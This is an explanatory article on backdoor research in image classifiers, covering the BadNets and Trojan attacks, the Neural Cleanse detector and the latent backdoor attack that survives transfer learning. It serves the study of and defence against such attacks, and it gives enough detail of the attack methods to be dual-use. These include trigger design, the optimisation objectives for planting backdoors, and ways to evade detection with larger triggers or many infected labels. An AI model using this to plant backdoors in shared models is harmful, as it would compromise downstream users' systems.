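# Ben Zhao and SAND Lab's research on backdoors in neural networks: Neural Cleanse and latent backdoors

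## Backdoors in neural networks before 2019

A backdoor (or trojan) is a rule hidden in a trained neural network that changes the network's output when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. A face recognition system with a backdoor might identify employees correctly for years, yet mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for the chief executive. In 2019 SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago, published two papers on backdoors. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) presented a method for finding a hidden trigger in a trained model. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) described a "latent" backdoor, which an attacker plants in a shared model and which becomes active only when someone else adapts that model. Both papers responded to work from the previous two years, in which other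 groups had shown how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor.

### Classifiers, triggers and target labels

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest probability is its answer. The classifier computes these probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so the output of layer i is a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of training images as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the resulting rules or can simply read them off the weights, of which there may be millions. A buyer can instead run the model on labelled images that were not used in training and count the correct answers.

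A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and a good backdoor barely changes it. The attacker also cares about the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label, the class the attacker has chosen. A buyer who has only ordinary test images cannot measure this rate. Wang and colleagues use the word backdoor only for rules that send inputs of any class to the target label if, and only if, the trigger is present.

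Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, by calculation, to make an unmodified model misclassify them. Each alteration normally works on only one image, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. However, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) mention in *BadNets* that "universal" perturbations can fool a model on many images. A more reliable distinction is that a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were prevented, since neural networks are designed to recognize properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

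Ordinary data poisoning changes the model but involves no trigger. If someone labels photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates before training, the model may learn the mistake and repeat it on new photographs of Obama. Such damage tends to be noticeable. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they point out that any test on held-out data would have exposed it. Attackers often use poisoned data to plant backdoors too, but the trigger confines the damage to inputs that the attacker controls.

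### BadNets

The idea of neural network backdoors goes back at least to 2013, when A. Geigel published "Neural network trojan", cited in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Several groups took up the idea in 2017, including one at New York University whose BadNets attack became one of the two that SAND Lab set out to defend against.

Gu and colleagues considered a user who either hires an outside party to train a model or downloads one that is already trained. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, changes their labels to the target and trains the network on the enlarged set. The user fixes the number and size of the layers in advance, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector. Training must instead produce one set of weights that both classifies ordinary images correctly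 and detects the trigger.

On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. The group ran the attack 90 times, once for each ordered pair of digits, labelling stamped images of the first digit as the second. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave stamped images the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. Stamped copies amounting to 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

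After digits, a toy problem, the group attacked a detector for American traffic signs. Stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, caused stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The group also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph of one sign, but it showed that a trigger can be a physical object.

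Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic sign networks that became active only when the trigger was in the image. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that pick out visual features. Much of the early work on defence started from the discovery of these neurons.

### The Trojan Attack

BadNets requires control of the training process, but companies that publish models often keep the training data private. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied what an attacker could do with only a downloaded model. Their method, usually called the Trojan Attack, has three stages.

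The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a small logo in one corner, and selects a neuron in a middle layer that the pixels in that region can strongly influence. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the colours inside the shape to maximise the neuron's output. In one face recognition test, the output rose from 0 to 107. An arbitrary logo works badly because it has a small, even effect on many neurons, and retraining the network to amplify those effects disrupts its normal behaviour.

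The attacker then creates a substitute for the missing training data. For each class the model recognises, the attacker starts with an average image and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. The resulting images seldom look like the person the class represents, but they work for retraining.

In the last stage, the attacker retrains only the layers after the selected neuron. The training data includes each synthetic image twice, once unmodified with its correct label and once with the trigger added and the target label. The retraining links the neuron to the target label, and the unmodified images help preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

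Liu and colleagues tested the attack on models for recognising faces, spoken digits, people's ages and the attitude of a sentence, and on a driving model. Across the first four, the attack succeeded on 96.58% of stamped inputs from the models' original data sets and on 97.15% of stamped inputs from elsewhere, while accuracy on clean original data fell by about 2.35 percentage points on average. The attack was least successful on the sentence model, at 90.8% and 88.6% respectively. The driving model, which outputs a steering angle rather than a class, ran off the road when the trigger sign stood beside it. In one series of tests on faces, an opaque stamp worked on 98.8% of the original images, while a less noticeable stamp with 70% transparency worked on only 36.2%.

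The whole attack ran on a laptop. The paper's claim that it takes less than a day does not fit the timings for the large face model, for which generating the substitute data alone took 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days. The other four models took between two and about seven hours each. The attacker needed neither the original data nor the computing power used in the original training.

### Transfer learning and shared models

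Few organisations could train a strong image model themselves. Yao and colleagues report that VGG-Face, a widely used face data set, has 2.6 million images, and ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, has 14 million. The usual alternative was transfer learning, in which a user adapts a model that someone else has already trained. The shared original is called the teacher model, and the adapted version is called the student model.

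To adapt a teacher with N layers, the user copies the first N − 1 and adds a new last layer with one output for each class in the new task, such as each employee in a building. The user then freezes the weights of the first K layers and trains the remaining layers on a small local data set. This works because early layers compute general features, such as edges and simple shapes, that are useful for many tasks. The publisher of the teacher usually recommends a value for K, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested K = N − 1, which leaves only the new last layer to train. Gu and colleagues estimated that a few hours of training on one graphics processor could often give state-of-the-art results, whereas training from scratch might take weeks on many machines.

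Attackers could exploit the practice of sharing pretrained models. In 2017 the most popular source of these models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that linked to 39 of them. Anyone could edit the page and change a link to lead to a different file. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no checksum, a short code that users can check to confirm that they have downloaded the file the publisher released. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch.

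It was less clear whether a backdoor in a teacher model would survive its adaptation into a student model. Yao and colleagues argue that an ordinary one would not. The attacker cannot target a class that the teacher does not have, and the user's training replaces the last layer, where an ordinary backdoor connects the trigger to its target label. On this view, the attacker could insert a backdoor only in the short time between the user's training and the student model's deployment.

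BadNets includes one direct test of whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, and the result suggests that it survives only in part. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored model for American traffic signs to Swedish ones, freezing the convolutional layers and retraining the rest on clean images. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model adapted from a clean original. Multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before release widened the gap, to 68.3% and 45.1%. The trigger still lowered accuracy after transfer, but the attacker could no longer choose which answer the model gave.

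### Defences in 2018

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed the most developed defence in *Fine-Pruning*. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also co-written BadNets. The three reasoned that if a backdoor relies on neurons that stay dormant on clean images, a defender can remove those neurons. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to fall.

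They then devised an attack to beat their own method. The attacker first prunes the network's idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the idle ones back as decoys for the defender to remove. To counter this, they followed pruning with fine-tuning, a little further training on clean images. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because clean images do not activate the backdoor's neurons, so training leaves their weights unchanged. In the decoy attack, the backdoor shares its neurons with the normal task, so fine-tuning does change their weights.

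The attack success rates for three ordinary backdoors were as follows.

| Backdoored model | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (trigger: a pair of sunglasses) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits (trigger: a noise pattern) | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs (trigger: a Post-it note) | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign figures measure something slightly different, because that attack aimed for any wrong answer rather than one target label, and such an attack is harder to stop. The method also generalized less well than these numbers suggest. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their own traffic sign model, the model's normal performance dropped rapidly.

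Other proposed defenses were less developed. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed three, including retraining and a check for anomalous inputs, but tested them only on MNIST. The Trojan Attack paper suggested checking whether a model's mistakes were skewed towards one class, but Wang and colleagues found that this consistently failed on one of their infected models.

Users still lacked a way to tell whether a given model had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe Fine-Pruning and *Neural Trojans* as assuming that the user already knows the model is infected. This is slightly unfair to Fine-Pruning, which a cautious user could apply to every downloaded model, but the procedure doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor or what the trigger was. Activation Clustering could identify poisoned training examples from the patterns of neuron activity they cause. As Yao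 and colleagues note, however, it needs the full training set, including the poisoned examples, which someone who has only downloaded the model doesn't have.

### SAND Lab

SAND stands for Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng (who publishes as Haitao Zheng) direct the lab. Zhao has worked mostly on security and privacy in machine learning and mobile systems since 2016, according to his University of Chicago profile, and later became known for Glaze and Nightshade, tools that protect artists' work against generative AI. Bolun Wang, a student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was first author of *Neural Cleanse*, with Yuanshun Yao, Shawn Shan and Huiying Li of Chicago and Bimal Viswanath of Virginia Tech. Yao and Li wrote the latent backdoor paper with Zheng and Zhao. Most of the group had already worked on shared models. In *With Great Training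 Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied how an attacker who knows a public teacher model can use that knowledge to make student models built from it misclassify images, without a backdoor.

The University of Chicago's April 2019 news item *Computer scientists design way to close ‘backdoors’ in AI-based security systems* presents the threat as a scene from a spy film. An agent wearing an odd earring gets past a face recognition system because someone placed a "sleeper cell" in its software months or years before. The item acknowledges that no criminal use of the method had yet been documented. It also calls the lab's paper "the first to fight back", which overlooks Fine-Pruning.

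Zhao said in the same item that the work had attracted interest from the US intelligence community, along with a new funding programme. He did not name the programme, but the timing fits TrojAI, a project on hidden backdoors run by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. The project's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), dates TrojAI's first announcement to February 2019 and its start to 2020.

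## Neural Cleanse, 2019: finding a hidden trigger by optimisation

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for a user who has obtained a trained classifier but does not fully trust it. The user has some computing power and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but none of the images that the attacker stamped with the trigger. The group wanted the user to be able to detect any backdoor, identify its target label and trigger, and disable it. Discarding the model would be simpler, but some users depend on a particular teacher model or lack the data to train a replacement.

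### Backdoors as shortcuts

A classifier in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Pushing every image into the region of one chosen label normally takes a large change, because a single fixed pattern has to override whatever each image shows. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger does this for the target label, so the change needed there cannot be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues express the idea as an inequality:

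δ_(∀→t) ≤ |T_t| ≪ min_(i≠t) δ_(∀→i)

Here δ_(∀→t) is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target label t, |T_t| is the size of the trigger, and the last term is the smallest change that would do the same for any other label i. The left half follows from the definition of a backdoor. The right half assumes that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, and that no uninfected label can be reached with a change nearly as small. The group also assumes that most labels are uninfected, since the method compares each label with the rest.

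### Trigger inversion

The user does not know the target label, so the method tests each label in turn as a possible target. For each one, it searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign that label to all the clean images. This search is called trigger inversion, and the pattern it produces is the reversed trigger.

A reversed trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern overwrites the image. For the pixel in row i and column j, and for each colour channel c, the stamped image is

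x′_(i,j,c) = (1 − m_(i,j)) · x_(i,j,c) + m_(i,j) · Δ_(i,j,c)

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays the same. The attackers' masks contained only zeros and ones. Allowing values in between lets an optimiser grow or shrink the mask in small steps.

Writing A(x, m, Δ) for the stamped image and f for the model, the search minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

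over m and Δ, for the clean images x. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the suspected label y_t a low probability. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight λ. For a mask of zeros and ones, the norm is just the number of pixels covered. Adam, a common form of gradient descent, adjusts the mask and the pattern step by step while the model's weights stay fixed.

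λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, the mask becomes too small to change the model's prediction, and if it is too low, the search returns a larger patch than necessary. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of clean images are still classified as the suspected label with the patch applied. As a result, the search finds a working trigger for practically every label, infected or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) confirms this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where the reversed triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models. The success rate therefore can't show whether a backdoor exists, so detection has to rely on the trigger's size.

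### The anomaly index

After one run per label, the user has a list of mask sizes and needs to know whether any of them is suspiciously small. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between the sizes and their own median. A few extreme values barely move either median, whereas they could badly distort a mean and a standard deviation. The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, as *UMD* (2023) explains. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. An unusually large mask only means that a label is hard to reach.

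An invented model with ten labels has mask sizes of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 90. The median is 71. The distances from it are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 4, 7, 11 and 19, and their median, the MAD, is 7. The first label's index is 59 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.7, so the method flags it. If the attacker used a bigger trigger and the first mask measured 55 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would drop to about 1.5. The method would then miss the backdoor, even though the infected label has the smallest mask.

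When a model has only two labels, the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes. Both are equally far from it, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that the method cannot detect a backdoor in any two-class model.

False alarms become more likely as the number of labels grows. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that a label is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, but that figure applies to one label at a time. If the sizes were normally distributed, each harmless label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling below the cut-off, and a clean ten-label model would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one false flag. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*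 (2019) reports a similar rate in an independent test, where Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 16% of 25 clean models with ten classes. *UMD* uses a cut-off that rises with the number of values compared. By its formula, the cut-off would be about 2.6 for ten labels and 3.9 for 1,283.

### Tests on six infected models

Wang and colleagues used the BadNets method to plant backdoors in four models. One classified MNIST digits, one classified German traffic signs (GTSRB), and two recognised faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. They also tested two face recognition models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, which the Trojan Attack's inventors had already infected. The triggers for these two models covered 7% of the image.

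The highest index was above 3 in every infected model and below 2 in every clean version. The result held when the group repeated the search with half of the test images instead of the training set, which is closer to what a real user would have. The sample is small, particularly for judging false alarms, because the two Trojan models came from the same clean original, so there were only five distinct clean models.

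In four of the infected models, the method flagged only the target label. In the other two, it also flagged innocent labels, one in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. Chance could produce about that many among YouTube Face's 1,283 labels if the trigger sizes were normally distributed, but the clean YouTube Face model had no flagged labels. Training the backdoor into the model may have made some other labels easier to reach as well. Wang and colleagues play down the false flags because these labels are more vulnerable than the rest and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is fair if the user only wants a safe model, but a user who wants to know whom the attacker meant to impersonate still has 24 candidates in YouTube Face.

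Running time grows with the number of labels. Scanning YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all, and a full scan of the larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days. The group found that the ranking of labels by mask size settles after a few steps of the search, so they paused the search there. They then finished it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for another 100 random labels, which they used to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours, gave the infected label almost the same index (3.92 instead of 3.91) and reduced the number of labels wrongly flagged to nine. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that papers on defences almost never report how much computation the defences need.

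### Original and reversed triggers

The reversed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, slightly better than the originals, but did not always look like them. The table compares the sizes of the original and reversed triggers (the L1 norm of the mask) and the neurons they activate. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger, and divided the number of neurons the two sets share by the number in either set.

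| Model | Labels | Original size | Reversed size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the reversed trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or off-colour. The two differ partly because the search penalises larger triggers and so drops any pixel the backdoor does not need. The model may also never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. In MNIST, a mask of size 12 was enough to activate a backdoor trained with a 16-pixel square.

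In the Trojan models, the reversed trigger was in a different place, looked nothing like the original and was a small fraction of its size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the Trojan Attack retrains a model around a few chosen neurons, with side effects on others, so that a wide range of patterns can set off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these. That is enough for detection, which only needs an unusually small mask, but the reversed trigger is a poor guide to the one the attacker will use. This mismatch also makes some of the remedies less reliable.

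### Three remedies

The quickest remedy is an input filter. The user stamps clean images with the reverse-engineered trigger, notes which neurons in the second-to-last layer respond most, and rejects any later input that activates them strongly. When the group set the filter to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images in each BadNets model, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models. The filter leaves the backdoor in place, and Wang and colleagues present filtering mainly as a way to gain time to repair the model.

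Unlike Fine-Pruning, neuron pruning starts by removing the neurons that respond most to the reversed trigger. In GTSRB, bringing the attack success rate close to zero required pruning about 30% of the layer, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to set off the backdoor on their own, but the network has so much redundancy that lower-ranked neurons can take over when those are removed. In YouTube Face, where the layer has only 160 neurons, pruning cut accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked much better, reducing the attack success rate to below 1% in all four BadNets models while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8%.

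Pruning failed on the Trojan Square model. After the group removed 30% of the neurons, the reversed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. A real user could test only with the reversed trigger, and would conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

In unlearning, training determines which weights change. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the reverse-engineered trigger on a fifth of them, and kept the correct labels. They then trained the model on this set for one pass so that it would learn to ignore the trigger. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the whole training set. They compared this method with the same procedure using the attacker's original trigger, which a real user would not have, and with training on clean images alone. The table gives the original trigger's success rate in each case.

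| Model | Before | Reversed trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Unlearning was the only remedy that worked well on all six models. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, in GTSRB, and rose from about 71% to 79% in the Trojan models, which the attack had damaged. The last column shows that the reversed trigger was essential for the BadNets models but made little difference for the Trojan models, because training on clean images was enough to reset the few neurons the attack depended on.

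Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but ten to a hundred times less than training from scratch. A weakness of the experiment is that the repair used original training images, which someone who has downloaded a model may not have. The group reports that the amount of data made little difference, but it repeated only the detection step with test images, not the repair.

### Attacks that strain the method

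Wang and colleagues then tried to break their own defence. They made the trigger more complicated by replacing the white square with one of randomly coloured pixels, but the method still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models.

Making the trigger larger did help the attacker. In GTSRB, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, or about 19% of the image, because the infected label's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit depends on the size of the masks for uninfected labels, which tend to be larger when there are more labels. The method still caught triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, compared with 18% in MNIST.

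An attacker can also infect many labels at once, each with its own trigger, so that small masks are no longer unusual. If four of the ten labels in the invented example had masks of 12, their index would fall from 5.7 to about 2.7, and with five it would be 0.67. In GTSRB, detection became unreliable once the group had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. Trigger inversion still recovered the right triggers, so a cautious user could inspect them by eye or unlearn the recovered trigger for every label. With all 43 labels infected, this unlearning reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

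When several triggers lead to the same label, each search returns only one pattern. The group tested this on GTSRB with nine white squares in different positions, all leading to one label. One round of detection and unlearning removed only one trigger, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from certain classes, are harder to detect because the standard search looks for a pattern that works on images of every class, and these backdoors may not have one. Wang and colleagues propose running the search separately for each pair of source and target labels. They report that this worked on an MNIST model with one infected pair, which is a very light test. Searching every pair also multiplies the running time by the number of labels, so the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face would become about nine months. They suggest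 a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the running time, but leave its evaluation to future work.

The standard search misses many of these backdoors. In the ten-class test that produced the 16% false alarm rate, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* also compared models whose backdoors worked from every class with models whose backdoors were trained on a single class. Neural Cleanse caught all of the models with every-class backdoors, but only 36% or 16% of those with single-class backdoors, depending on the trigger.

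### The claim to be first

Wang and colleagues call Neural Cleanse the first "robust and generalizable" system for detecting and mitigating backdoors. They name Fine-Pruning and *Neural Trojans* as the only defences evaluated before it, but leave out two from November 2018. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found poisoned training images by the statistical trace they leave in a network's feature representations, and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) had a similar aim. Both methods need the poisoned training set. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented a rival detector in *TABOR*, and still described Neural Cleanse as possibly the only existing method that could inspect a model without that data. The claim to be first therefore holds up among methods that don't need the training set.

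The claim that the method is "generalizable" is harder to defend, because the experiments covered two ways of planting a backdoor and only in image classifiers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of input would need a new measure of how vulnerable a label is, since there may be no obvious equivalent of counting pixels.

The limits on Neural Cleanse's robustness are not equally serious. A patch covering a fifth of a traffic sign is easy to see, and infecting many labels gives a careful user more to find. A source-specific backdoor is a more serious problem because it doesn't make the attack easier to notice, and the only remedy offered was too slow for large models. Even so, Qiu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with two later detectors in 2022 and judged it the most robust of the three, although it almost always failed on very deep networks.

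## Latent backdoors, 2019, and later attacks that survive fine-tuning

Neural Cleanse tests a model's labels one at a time, so it can only find a backdoor whose target label is already in the model. The lab's second paper of 2019 describes a backdoor whose target label is missing from the published model. Yao and colleagues designed it to survive transfer learning, which removes an ordinary backdoor's link to its target label by replacing the model's last layer.

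They solved this by connecting the trigger to an earlier layer. Each internal layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature representation, and the later layers classify the image from those numbers alone. The paper's example is a face recognition model that has no label for Elon Musk. The attacker alters it so that any face with a certain tattoo produces nearly the same numbers as Musk's face in a layer that users normally freeze. If Tesla then adapts the model to recognise its staff, it completes the backdoor by training a new last layer to label those numbers as Musk.

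### How the attack works

The attacker needs a clean teacher model, some images of the target class and a set of similar images from other classes, but none of the user's data. The attacker first retrains the teacher with a temporary last layer that includes the target class. This matters most when the teacher's task differs from the user's, for example when a face model will later identify people by their irises. The attacker then runs two optimisations, one to design the trigger and one to adjust the weights. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, which removes the target class, and publishes the teacher with the usual advice on which layers to freeze.

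In the first optimisation, the mask m and the model's weights stay fixed, and only the trigger's colours Δ change. Let h(x) be the feature representation of image x in the chosen layer, and A(x, m, Δ) the stamped image, as in Neural Cleanse. The search minimises

Σ_x Σ_(x_t) D(h(A(x, m, Δ)), h(x_t))

where x runs over all the attacker's images, x_t runs over those of the target class, and D is the mean squared difference. Neural Cleanse's search is similar, but it aims for an output label and also tries to shrink the mask.

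The second optimisation keeps the trigger fixed and changes the weights. For each image x with correct label y, it minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ · D(h(A(x, m, Δ)), φ)

where φ is the list of numbers closest overall to the features of the target's images. Since D is a squared difference, φ is simply their average. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, the second pulls the features of stamped images towards φ, and λ sets the balance between them.

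The attack needs both steps. When the group tried 100 randomly coloured triggers on traffic signs, fewer than 20% of stamped images received the target label. Yao's dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), adds that plain white, yellow and blue squares worked less than 5.5% of the time.

The choice of layer is a compromise. Users are more likely to freeze an early layer, but early layers output far more values (about 25,000 in the face model), and the second optimisation often failed there. The earliest layers that worked well were close to the output, such as layer 14 of 16 in that model. The attack therefore relies on users retraining very little of the teacher.

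### The lemma and its conditions

Yao and colleagues state the central claim as a lemma. If the user freezes at least the student's layers up to the injected one, and the target is one of the student's classes, the latent backdoor becomes active "with a high probability". They prove this by noting that the frozen layers give the same output in the student as in the teacher, so stamped images and real images of the target remain very similar at that point. The similarity carries over to the final output, however the user trains the remaining layers. If the student is accurate on clean images, it should assign stamped images to the target "with the same probability".

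The user controls the first condition, since the attacker can only recommend which layers to freeze. The proof also needs a second condition that the lemma omits. Let g be the student's layers after the injected one, so the student's output for an image x is g(h(x)). A stamped image gets the target label only if its features fall on the target's side of g's boundary between classes. The user trains g after the attacker has finished, and the boundary could fall between two very similar sets of features. Being "very similar" therefore guarantees the target label only if the remaining difference is smaller than the distance to the boundary.

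The paper's results show that this condition can fail. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker had a single image of the target. The student model had the right layers frozen and classified 97.5% of clean images correctly. The lemma's reasoning would predict that the attack succeeds at about the same rate, but the measured average was 46.6%. One image doesn't represent the features of a whole class well, and about half of the stamped digits ended up on the wrong side of the boundary. The lemma is better read as an explanation of why the attack can work than as a guarantee that it will.

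### Results on four tasks

The group tested four pairs of teacher and student tasks, with a square trigger covering 4% of the image. The attacker's images of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data but were not used in training. The last column gives the average success rate when the attacker had only one image of the target.

| Student task (teacher task) | Images of target | Attack success | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher | Success with one image |
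|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 (digits 0–4) | 45 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| US traffic signs (German signs) | 50 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Faces of 65 people (other faces) | 45 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Irises of 520 people (faces) | 3 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 78.6% |

The attack also needed few images of other classes. For faces, four images per class were enough for 100% success, and images of only two other people gave 83.6%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the single-image attack did worst on digits because that model is small and gives the attacker less room to adjust its features. Real teacher models are usually large.

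In three tasks, students from infected teachers had about the same clean accuracy as students from clean teachers. In the face task, where the attack worked best, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, so the student made about three times as many mistakes. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracies as comparable. Other choices of injected and frozen layers also lowered the face model's accuracy, by 3.4 to 6 percentage points. A user who had only the infected teacher would have no clean one to compare it with and might blame the training data for the lower accuracy.

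Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) presented the work that November at CCS, a computer security conference, under the plainer title *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The main figures are the same in the May preprint, the conference talk and the dissertation. The slides for the talk show the face model's accuracy down 5.6%, directly beneath the statement that the attack "does not compromise the model accuracy".

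### Tests with real photographs

In a second set of tests, the attacker's images of the target came from a different source than the student's training data. For traffic signs, the group photographed stop signs on American streets with smartphones. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with all the photographs and 67.1% of the time with only one. Since the stop sign was the target, the danger is that a car would brake suddenly at some other sign. The dissertation instead describes a car driving through a stop sign, which would require a different target.

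In the iris recognition test, the attacker cropped five images of the target's eyes from headshots found on Google. The student model was trained on 160 smartphone photographs of eight volunteers. The attack worked 90.8% of the time with all five crops and 77.1% with one. The volunteers were students in the lab, and telling eight people apart is much easier than telling apart the 520 in the earlier test.

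For the third test, the group imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future US president and plants backdoors for several likely candidates years in advance. They used low-resolution headshots of politicians for the attack and trained the student on video frames of 13 members of Congress. With one politician as the target, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with ten headshots and 90.0% with one. The success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets in the same teacher and fell to 60% with nine.

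The photographs make the attacker's preparation more realistic, but the trigger was still a square in the corner of the image. Gu and colleagues had photographed a sticker on a real sign for BadNets, but the latent backdoor tests did not include a physical trigger.

### Four defences

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task, starting with their own, Neural Cleanse. They report that it found nothing in the teacher, which has no target label to test, or in a student without the target class. The more important test was on a student that does include the target class, where the backdoor is active. There, Neural Cleanse produced a reversed trigger that differed greatly from the real one, which the group counted as a failure. They suggest that a search running from the input to the final label can't detect a change aimed at an intermediate layer.

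This evidence is weak. The paper gives no detection rate or anomaly index for the student model. Neural Cleanse had detected both Trojan Attack models from mask size alone, even though the reversed triggers looked nothing like the originals. An active latent backdoor still makes the model assign one label to images stamped with the trigger, so a small pattern that does this must exist. The experiment shows that Neural Cleanse failed to recover the trigger, but not whether it would have flagged the model.

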